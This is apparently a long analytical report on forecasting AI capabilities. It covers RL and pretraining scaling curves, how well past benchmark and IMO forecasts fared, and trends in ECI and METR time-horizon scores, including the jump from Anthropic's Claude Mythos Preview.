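| GPU-hours | Share of the total gain | Added by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6,250 | 28% | |
| 12,500 | 56% | 28 points |
| 25,000 | 80% | 25 points |
| 50,000 | 93% | 13 points |
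| 100,000 | 98% | 5 points |

Extending the run by half would add 16% of the total gain if done at 12,500 GPU-hours, but only 3% if done at 50,000.

The researchers fitted the curve to data up to 50,000 GPU-hours, and the second half of the run followed the extrapolation closely. This was an easy test because the second half added only about 5% of the total gain, or at most 3 percentage points of pass rate, so a forecast of no change would also have been close. They trained a larger model to 45,000 GPU-hours and fitted its curve to data up to 16,000, by which point it had made about 90% of its gain. A typical shorter run continued to 16,000 GPU-hours and had also made about 90% of its gain by 8,000, where the fit ended.

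The S-curve did avoid overestimating the ceiling, as other formulas would have. A power law fitted to the same part of the longest run, without the first 1,500 GPU-hours, predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. When the researchers left out the first 5,000 hours instead, the power law's ceiling dropped to 0.74, while the S-curve still gave 0.645. The researchers also correctly forecast that a run with longer answers would start more slowly but finish higher. A developer halfway through a stable run can therefore probably tell how much more the run will improve the model. The experiments are weaker evidence for forecasts made from the first tenth of a run.

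Some changes in method raised the ceiling. Using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, a much larger gain than the longest run made in its second half. Larger batches and longer answers also helped. The larger model had a ceiling of 0.71 and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute. By comparison, three repeats of the same recipe gave ceilings within about 0.015 of each other. An outsider who knew only the low-precision curve would have taken 0.52 as the limit, even though the developer could pass it with just a technical fix.

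A curve fitted to a healthy run also cannot predict that the run will break down. The team's starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's did so after about 6,000. In both cases, more and more of the model's answers were exceeding the length limit. Once 10% to 15% of answers ran over, performance usually fell and did not recover unless the researchers intervened. Only the developer can monitor a private run for this problem.

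### Tests of the RL curves in 2026

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried the same kind of forecast on Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They trained one copy on maths and another on maths and programming. For each copy, they fitted the S-curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling, to the first 200 steps. They then continued training to step 350, by which point each copy had used nearly twice as much compute as at step 200.

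The two curves were often almost identical over the first 200 steps, and both fitted very well. After that, the maths-only model kept closer to the straight line, while the other model levelled off and fell below the line's prediction. A close fit to past results therefore did not show whether the gains were about to slow down.

The forecasts worked well for maths and for the average of all the tests, but less well for programming and planning. Khatri and colleagues had measured the pass rate on problems like those used in training, but a public test may be quite different from those problems. In the Cheng experiments, the same maths training moved the scores of Qwen and another open model, Gemma, in opposite directions on many tests outside maths.

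Even on one test, whether a model's score rises or falls can depend on how many attempts it gets. RL often raised the share of problems that the models solved in one attempt but lowered the share that they solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. A developer that reports the best of many attempts might therefore show a smaller gain than one that reports single attempts, or even a loss. But on BoxNet, a task the original Qwen model rarely solved, the share solved in one attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

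How much a model gains from RL also depends on its pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that models with lower pretraining loss did better in RL, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.99 that became stronger as RL compute increased. Before a run nears its ceiling, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds a fixed amount to the reward. Pretraining loss also predicted the ceiling, but only the models with 20 million parameters provided enough data to estimate where the ceiling was. If this pattern holds in large models, a developer that has just pretrained a better model has reason to expect more from its next RL run too.

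### From loss to test scores

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, while a test may depend on a few skills. Tests can also turn steady improvement into a jump. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about 1% of the time. Its success rate rises to 12% at 90% accuracy per step, 36% at 95%, and 67% at 98%. A forecaster who had seen only the first two results would probably not expect the last.

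*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzes 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often test scores follow a regular trend as loss falls. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the others, they jumped suddenly, got worse, rose and then fell, varied a lot from model to model, or showed no trend.

Some of this irregularity comes from the experiments. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study with somewhat different models and question formats. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, had an irregular trend in one study and a regular one in the other. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of loss. The 39% therefore applies to one set of experiments, and better methods might raise it. A forecaster should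 still check that a test's trend has been regular before extending it.

Loss is a better guide when the training data stays the same. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence from 2025 that models with different designs have similar abilities if they are trained on the same data and have the same loss. In their own experiments, the relationship between loss and score on several easy tasks was the same for both designs they compared. This relationship no longer holds when the data changes. A developer can check whether it has changed its data between two models, but outsiders usually have to guess.

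Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did not use loss. They collected scores on six benchmarks for about 5,000 open models and tested more than 2,000 others themselves. Many were modified versions of the same pretrained models but had very different scores, so the researchers estimated an upper boundary, the score that only 2% of models exceed at a given amount of pretraining compute. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, usually three months later.

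On four of the six benchmarks, at least about 96% of new models scored below the boundary, close to the intended 98%. Newer models beat the old boundary too often on the other two, a test of following instructions and, above all, the hard maths problems of MATH Level 5. The estimated boundary for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 over the period covered by the data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge.

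This is useful for an outsider who has to predict a few months ahead, since the developer's compute may be easier to estimate than its loss. But the researchers checked each boundary only at amounts of compute that earlier models had already covered. Their result shows that better training methods usually did not move the boundary much in three months, but not how well the boundary predicts a model with more compute than any before it. A new model can also fall well below the boundary. A forecaster who relied on the older maths results would have been badly wrong, because developers were finding better ways to train models for those problems.

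### Data, recipes and new curves

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to find out which kinds of improvement move the return curve. They took public recipes for building and training a language model, and public collections of training text, from the years 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations, such as an old recipe with new data. They couldn't compare the models by loss because the training data differed, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

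At 10^19 operations, switching from 2019 to 2025 data helped as much as multiplying compute by 12.0, and the change in recipes helped as much as multiplying it by 3.7. Patel and Han describe the gain from data as 3.24 times as large as the gain from recipes. Since compute multipliers compound, comparing doublings is fairer. The new data was equivalent to 3.6 doublings of compute and the new recipes to 1.9, so data contributed about twice as much.

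In 2019, the data was about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, public datasets came from the whole web, and trained classifiers picked the text most likely to improve a model. The recipes had also changed in many ways, including how the model's parameters are updated and how the model tracks word order. The gains from data and recipe were mostly independent, since adding one effect for each explained 88% of the variation in scores. A developer could therefore improve its data without waiting for a new model design.

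If the two gains multiply, they are equivalent to about 44 times the compute over six years, or 1.9 times a year. At that average rate, the gain over five months would be only 1.3 times. But a developer may switch to a new data set in a single training run, so one private interval might include several years of average gains and the next might include none. The recipes and data are also public, and a leading developer may have better ones.

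Forecasts that aren't based on compute can also fail after a change of method. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether AI judges could predict a model's ability on hard problems by reading its correct solutions to easy ones. The judges compared each new model's solutions with those of models from the previous half-year. For models from late 2025 and early 2026, their squared error was 5.3 times smaller than the error from assuming that new models would be no better than the average old one. But when the comparison models came from late 2024, the judges underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. These models solved problems differently, so the older ones were a poor basis for comparison.

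### From small runs to frontier runs

The Patel and Han experiment used models far smaller than the ones outsiders want to predict. Its largest runs used 10^19 operations, while Zhang and colleagues estimate benchmark scores for models trained with 10^24, or 100,000 times as many. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may help small models more than large ones, which have room to learn from worse text as well. But improved recipes may matter more in large models than the factor of 3.7 suggests. Much of the work on recipes has gone into preventing problems that appear only at scale, such as unstable training or running out of memory, and small experiments don't measure the benefit of that work.

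Errors in a fitted curve also grow with distance from the data. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same kind of law several times, each time to a different sample of 128 runs at each of four model sizes up to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales because the estimates of the floor varied widely. The floor matters little over a short private interval, but a great deal when predicting a model with billions of parameters from models with a few million.

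The same problem can change which design looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared two placements, pre-norm and post-norm, for the normalization layers that keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range. Pre-norm did better at the sizes they tested. The fitted curves implied that post-norm would eventually overtake it if each design had its own floor, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if both had the same floor. They could not tell from the small runs which assumption was right.

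Khatri and colleagues ran their RL experiments on fairly short maths and programming problems, and left long tasks with many rounds of interaction for future work. Their fits may therefore not apply to the training of agents, which work on a task for hours and use other software.

A developer can narrow these gaps by using its own data and tasks to train models at several sizes between the smallest and the one it plans to release. Lourie and colleagues note that such experiments, rather than the final training run, now make up most of the cost of developing a model. Outsiders rarely see the results, so they have to use curves from smaller models trained on different data.

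## How past forecasts of AI test results turned out

Since 2021, many outsiders have predicted what AI systems would score on a particular test by a particular date, without seeing the developers' training runs. Most of these forecasts were for dates a few months to three years away, so we can now compare many of them with the results.

### MATH and MMLU

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned some of the first forecasts of AI test results in August 2021. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for 30 June of each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition problems without multiple-choice answers, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. For June 2022, the forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI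 Forecasting One Year In*, reports that the actual scores were 50.3% and 68%, both of which the forecasters had considered very unlikely.

The forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise 6 points from 6.9%, where it stood when the contest began, but it rose 43. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty they could express, which explains at most part of the error. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record. Samotsvety faced no such limit, yet it gave only about a one in four chance that the score would be above 50.3% even in 2026. Progress was slower than the contest forecasters expected on a test of recognising images altered to mislead the model.

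The 50.3% came from Google's model Minerva, and Google published the result on the day of the deadline. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the best published score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. Even someone forecasting on 29 June could have been wrong by 43 points, because Minerva already existed but outsiders had not seen it.

The next round of forecasts was more accurate. In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. According to his *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd forecast on the website Metaculus did slightly better, while Hypermind's forecasters again put far too little probability on the MMLU result. Steinhardt had estimated how much each likely improvement would add to MATH accuracy,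 such as 6 points for a larger and better-trained model. He thought a total gain of 14 points was easy to imagine, but accuracy rose by 18. He had forgotten that developers also train larger models on more data.

In the same year, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people between June and October. Some were experts in fields such as AI, and others were superforecasters, generalists with strong records on many kinds of question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities they gave to what later happened:

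| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school pupils. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems worth 7 points each. About the top 8% receive gold medals. The problems are new every July, and AI developers prepare unreleased systems for them, so the contest is a public test at the end of a period of private development.

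AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed in late 2021 about whether an AI system would reach gold standard by 2025. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the probability at less than 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Christiano noted that there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, were more optimistic, but one person's bet moved their price from 58% to 40%.

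In a comment on the bet, a former IMO silver medallist argued that whether an AI won gold would depend heavily on the year's problems. On a problem set like 2015's, a specialised program might score 35 of the 42 points while still being far from able to solve the hardest problem.

In 2024, Google's system AlphaProof, together with a geometry program, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), scoring 28 points, which is silver standard. Google gave it several days, much longer than the contestants had. Christiano had put only about 20% on an AI reaching bronze or silver by 2025. There had been a public sign of progress in April, when a paper reported that a geometry program could solve 27 of 30 past IMO geometry problems, slightly more than a typical gold medallist.

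Just before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, provided that Google released its results. It gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, and a 5% chance that a language model would either solve problem 3 or 6, usually the hardest, or find a really creative solution. Any five of the six problems include problem 3 or 6, so the forecast implied at most a 5% chance that a language model would solve five.

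OpenAI and Google announced that unreleased language models had each solved the first five problems of the 2025 International Math Olympiad (IMO), scoring 35 points, the minimum for gold. OpenAI's model worked under contest conditions, without tools or internet access, according to the announcement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. Undated comments on Manifold's prediction market *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025?* mention prices of 63% and 65%, which suggest that outsiders thought gold fairly likely. Epoch AI, however, had expected it from a different kind of system.

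Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher who said that people at leading developers usually know what the best systems can do months before anyone else, but that OpenAI's IMO result surprised many researchers at the company too. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the team says it had only three members, one of whom had been working on the technique for a while and thought that a push of a couple of months might be enough.

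After the 2025 International Math Olympiad, Manifold's traders put the chance of a perfect AI score in 2026 at 70%. A later Manifold page, *Perfect score achieved by an AI model in the International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2026?*, shows 62%. One trader remarked that the price had stayed between 60% and 70% for a year, so the traders had apparently learned little from the new models released in that time.

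In July, the Chinese company RedNote's model dots-note-3.0 scored a perfect 42 points on the maths Olympiad, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). Huawei also announced a perfect score. Only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved one, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Наздогнав людей* (2026). An investor tested four other AI systems on the problems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported 42 points for each. The test was informal, but it suggests that RedNote's result was not just luck.

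### AI Digest's survey for 2025

From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict benchmark scores for the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents. Most of those with AI experience had five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table uses the results in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* and adds the predicted gain as a share of the actual gain. The last column gives the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the result.

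| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Predicted share of gain | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% | 86% |
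| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% | 77% |

Overall, about 81% of the intervals contained the result, almost exactly the intended share. Epoch AI later raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, so the forecasts in that row may look slightly better than they were. Only about a third of respondents gave intervals, and there were only five outcomes, so the good average could partly be luck. Still, these forecasters were much better calibrated than the Hypermind forecasters of 2021.

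The combined median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath was almost exactly right because it fell between a group of earlier forecasts that were too low and a group of later ones that were too high. OpenAI announced its model o3 while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. That score was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. Epoch AI reports that the median before the announcement was about 30 points too low and the median afterwards was about 10 points too high.

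The starting score also came from OpenAI's own test, while Epoch AI ran the test that decided the result. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was only 18.7%. The year's gain was 22 points if both scores come from Epoch AI, compared with 17 in the table.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher scores than other forecasters but were about as accurate. A much smaller group on Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* was too optimistic. Its median forecasts were 65.7% for FrontierMath (15 forecasters) and 1.25 for RE-Bench (12 forecasters). Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her benchmark predictions had also been somewhat too high.

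### Forecasts for 2026 and beyond

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project launched a second survey in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, with questions that run to the end of the year. Cotra has already scored some of her predictions from January. For each of five areas, such as video and maths, she named an easier task that she thought AI had an 80% chance of doing in 2026 and a harder one that she gave a 20% chance. If she was well calibrated, AI should have done about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December.

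In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she reports that by 13 August AI had done or probably done three of the easier milestones, including solving the hardest IMO problem. It had not clearly done any of the harder ones, although she thought it had achieved the maths one "in spirit" by proving new results. She estimates that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Maths was furthest ahead of her forecasts, while organising events and making videos were roughly on schedule. Her forecast for the time horizon on software tasks already looked too low in early March. She warns that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

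The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists and others several times a year. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. That averages about 4 percentage points a year over the 15 years to 2040.

One question put to the panel asked how a future vote between scenarios of AI progress would split, so the answers are predicted vote shares, not probabilities. A forecaster who is sure that a scenario will get 55% of the votes is also sure that it will win. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) pointed this out, and the institute corrected its wording.

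### Language models as forecasters

There is little direct evidence on how well language models forecast benchmark scores. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on a related task, forecasting scientific advances. Its question set, CUSP, covers 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026. The researchers scored each model on advances that came after its training data ended.

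The models were bad at predicting whether an advance would happen. They answered between 45% and 53% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, while answering "no" every time would have scored 57%. They were better at choosing which of four methods would work, and GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79% of the time.

All six models predicted dates that were too late on average. The mean error was 9.5 months for GPT-5.4, 35.9 for GPT-4o and 4.9 for Llama 3.3. Llama 3.3 predicted dates most accurately but was worst at choosing methods, so it may just tend to guess early dates. GPT-5.4 came within three months of the right date only 15% of the time, which is not accurate enough to predict private improvement over a few months.

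Part of this lateness probably comes from how the researchers chose the questions. CUSP can only include advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose an advance is equally likely to come in any month of the next four years. A sensible forecaster would guess the midpoint, 24 months. If we check only the advances that came in the first year, after 6 months on average, the guesses will be 18 months too late on average, even though the forecaster made no mistake.

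On more general questions, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that by May 2026, the best models were close to the Metaculus crowd but still far behind professional forecasters.

### Why the forecasts were wrong

Unreleased models explain some of the largest errors. In the 2022 tournament, one participant skipped the MMLU question because he had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so at least some of the other participants were trying to predict a gain that OpenAI had already measured. Minerva and o3 each raised the best score by more than 20 points in a single announcement, which made forecasts from the day before out of date.

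Errors in a forecast's growth rate are hard to separate from errors in its starting point. The AI Digest survey's revenue question allows a rough estimate of each, although revenue isn't a test score. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as much. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but by December OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $6.4 billion. If forecasters multiplied the figure they saw, the four-month-old starting point made their answer too low by a factor of 1.36, about as much as the factor of 1.40 from underestimating growth over the following year.

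Forecasts can be too low or too high when forecasters misjudge a test's difficulty. Some respondents thought OSWorld would require good vision, which language models often lack, but models can do many of its tasks without looking at the screen. Epoch AI's reviewer had considered a score of 75% reasonable on FrontierMath because about three quarters of the problems are at undergraduate or graduate level. The models reached only 40.7%, because the official levels did not match how hard the problems were for them. Forecasters also expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to approach the maximum quickly, but the models Epoch AI had tested could solve only 87% of the problems between them.

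Difficulty matters even more at the IMO, because it has only six problems and the medal cutoffs depend on the human scores. In three of the ten years before 2025, full marks on four problems would have earned gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems solved in 2025 were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder. A gold medal was therefore possible without a new level of ability. But those earlier systems included AlphaProof, which is specialised. The best public language models had solved only two of six problems in a similar American contest that year, so language models had probably improved considerably at writing proofs.

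Many respondents also expected developers to withhold high Cybench scores, since a model that does well might be useful for cyberattacks. Developers reported such scores anyway, and respondents underestimated Cybench scores more than those on the other four benchmarks.

### Extrapolation and expert judgement

On the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that have known answers, individual experts and superforecasters did not beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. The median of all participants was much more accurate than a typical individual and probably slightly better than predicting no change, but it did not beat the trend rule.

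Those 38 questions also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and clean energy, where little changed or trends continued. Predicting no change would have been badly wrong for MATH, and in 2021 there was hardly any trend to extend. But a trend can help once there are several comparable results. Epoch AI thinks the Cybench forecasts were low partly because respondents relied on how hard the test looked and did not extrapolate from earlier scores. At the IMO, extending the rise from 28 points in 2024 to 35 in 2025 would have correctly predicted 42 for 2026, although two results under different conditions are too few to trust.

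Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked how much comparable data forecasters have. Of 62 selected AI systems, only seven had both a public estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Test makers also revise their tests. Using seven systems with results on both the old and updated versions of METR's time-horizon test, Costa found that a doubling on the old version corresponded to an increase of about 2.3 times on the new one. A forecaster who applied the old growth rate to the new test would have predicted too small a gain, even if progress had continued at the same speed.

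## Trends in published capability scores

An outsider can forecast a developer's next result without knowing its compute or methods. Forecasters usually plot the scores of released models against their release dates, fit a straight line and extend it to the next release. They need a scale on which better models can still score higher, so they mostly use METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

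### Growth in the ECI and in time horizons

Epoch AI fitted one line to the ECI scores of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and another to those of non-reasoning models. It used the scores available on 1 September 2026 and included only models that set a record for their kind. Scores rose by 6 points a year across the ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. They rose by 14 points a year across the 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A private interval of five months therefore corresponds to a gain of about 2.5 points at the non-reasoning rate and 5.8 at the reasoning rate.

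METR's time horizon grows by doubling, so its trend is a straight line only on a logarithmic scale. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, each from a fit that starts at a different date. The table applies each to Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon in that edition is 5.3 hours.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth in five months | Horizon after five months | Horizon after a year |
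|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 1.7× | 9 hours | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.2× | 12 hours | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 3.3× | 18 hours | 93 hours |

The measured rate also depends on the choice of tasks. For the new edition, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and remeasured 14 of its 33 models. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties.

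### Testing curves on later models

A curve that fits past scores well may still forecast badly. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to early scores, such as ECI scores up to June 2024, and measured its error on models from the following six months. Then it added the next model to the fit and repeated the test.

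On three of the four measures (the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of maths benchmarks), progress had sped up since 2023. The best forecasts came from fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several curves that bend steadily upward forecast almost as well, so the test could not establish the current rate of growth.

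On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. WeirdML V2 has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a change of slope would be hard to detect. Epoch AI also warns that the other three measures consist mostly of programming and maths, where a program can check the answers and developers can easily train with RL. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

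The two-line curve also benefits from hindsight, because a forecaster in August 2024 had no reasoning models to fit a second line to. Ho and colleagues found that a single line fitted at the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

The date of the acceleration is uncertain even in hindsight. In an earlier fit by Epoch AI, growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before o1-mini was released, and growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

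Ho and colleagues tested how soon a forecaster could detect a speed-up, using simulated histories in which they knew the true rate of improvement. With moderate noise, their method detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months, but it also reported a speed-up in 38% of the histories that had none. If 20 of 100 real periods contained a speed-up and the method detected them all, it would also flag about 30 of the other 80, so only 40% of the speed-ups it reported would be real.

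### Yearly gains in efficiency

A line through the scores combines the effects of compute and better methods. To separate them, Ho and colleagues wrote a model's capability as

C = k·log(F) + b,

where F is training compute, k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within each generation differ in compute but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. They then calculated b for frontier models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

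At that rate, five months of better methods have the same effect as about 2.1 times the compute. Better methods alone would add 0.3 units of capability a year, a little over half of the frontier's yearly gain of 0.55. But the estimate depends heavily on k. The first two LLaMA generations imply factors of 5 and 4 a year, while LLaMA 3.1 implies 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. Over five months, that range corresponds to anything from no gain to a fivefold gain.

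*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls, for several levels of capability. The weighted mean of its estimates is nearly 60-fold a year, but the median is only 16-fold. The analysis leaves out proprietary models without good compute estimates, and some of these may have reached a level earlier and with less compute. Over five months, an outsider would predict a 3.2-fold gain in effective compute using the median rate, or a 5.5-fold gain using the mean.

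### Claude Mythos Preview

There was a large departure from a published trend in early 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February and announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. It gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws.

A line through eight Anthropic frontier models, ending with Opus 4.6, rises by 13.6 points a year on the AECI, the company's own index. Extending it would have predicted a gain of 2.3 points in the 61 days between Opus 4.6 and the announcement of Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line. If Opus 4.6 was exactly on the line, the actual gain was about 8.1 points, roughly three and a half times the forecast and equal to about seven months of progress at the earlier rate. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April, was only about 1.0 point above the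 same line.

Part of the jump could be measurement error. In the system card it published with Mythos Preview, Anthropic notes that most of its benchmarks were too easy for the model, so the error bars are large. The score also depends on which benchmarks go into the index. Using three possible breakpoints, Anthropic found that the slope was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep after the breakpoint as before it. The highest ratio comes from the shortest recent period, where the slope depends on Mythos Preview alone.

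The date for Mythos Preview is uncertain too. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the system card, Anthropic began using an early version internally on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. If that version was already as good as the final one, using the earlier date puts the model 1.6 points further above the line, with the other models kept at their release dates. But Zvi thinks, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, that Anthropic probably evaluated Mythos Preview after a longer delay than its other models. If Anthropic spent the delay improving the model, each extra month accounts for about 1.1 points of the jump.

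Zvi thinks Mythos Preview was above the line mainly because it is larger than the Opus models, and cites the result for Opus 4.7 as support. If Anthropic had found a method that improved models of every size, Opus 4.7 should probably have been above the line as well. But nine days may have been too short for Anthropic to apply a new method to Opus 4.7. Later Opus models are better evidence. The next table compares each gain in their public ECI scores with the gain that 14 points a year would have given.

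| From | To | Days | Gain at 14 points a year | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 | 75 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | 111 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | 73 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | 70 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | 42 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | 57 | 2.2 | 3.9 |

The series gained 6.6 ECI points in the 169 days from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, or 14.3 points a year. That is almost exactly the usual rate, so there is little sign of a lasting change in slope. The last gain was larger than expected, but individual models' ECI scores are uncertain by two or three points in each direction.

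Anthropic's best public scores also look more like a single jump than a faster trend. According to Anthropic (2026), Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Fable 5, released on 9 June, scored 2.7 points above a line that starts at Opus 4.6 and rises 14 points a year. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 rated that model as no more capable overall than Fable 5. By the time Opus 5 was released on 24 July, the line had risen to within a point of Fable 5's score. The jump would have been the start of a faster trend only if Anthropic had better unreleased models.

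AI assistance could produce a steeper trend, since each model would help build the next. Anthropic did not think this had caused the jump. After interviewing the people involved, it credited the gains it could identify to human research, but it did not publish the details. Its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall rate of progress, because testing ideas also takes compute. Mythos Preview could only affect later models. Anthropic said it did not know whether the steeper trend would continue.

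A larger model is the most likely explanation for most of the jump, and measurement error accounts for an unknown part. A developer can repeat a gain from model size only by increasing the size again. An outsider who multiplied the old slope by 4.3 after April would have predicted a gain of about 27 AECI points by late September, compared with 6 at the old rate.

### What a fitted line leaves out

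Few models set records, so each one strongly affects the trend line. Anthropic's slope of 13.6 is based on eight models. Small revisions to scores can also change which models count as record-setters. In the data for Epoch AI's earlier fit, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2, released three weeks later, scored 152.0. By September 2026, the scores were 153.1 and 153.3, which put GPT-5.2 ahead.

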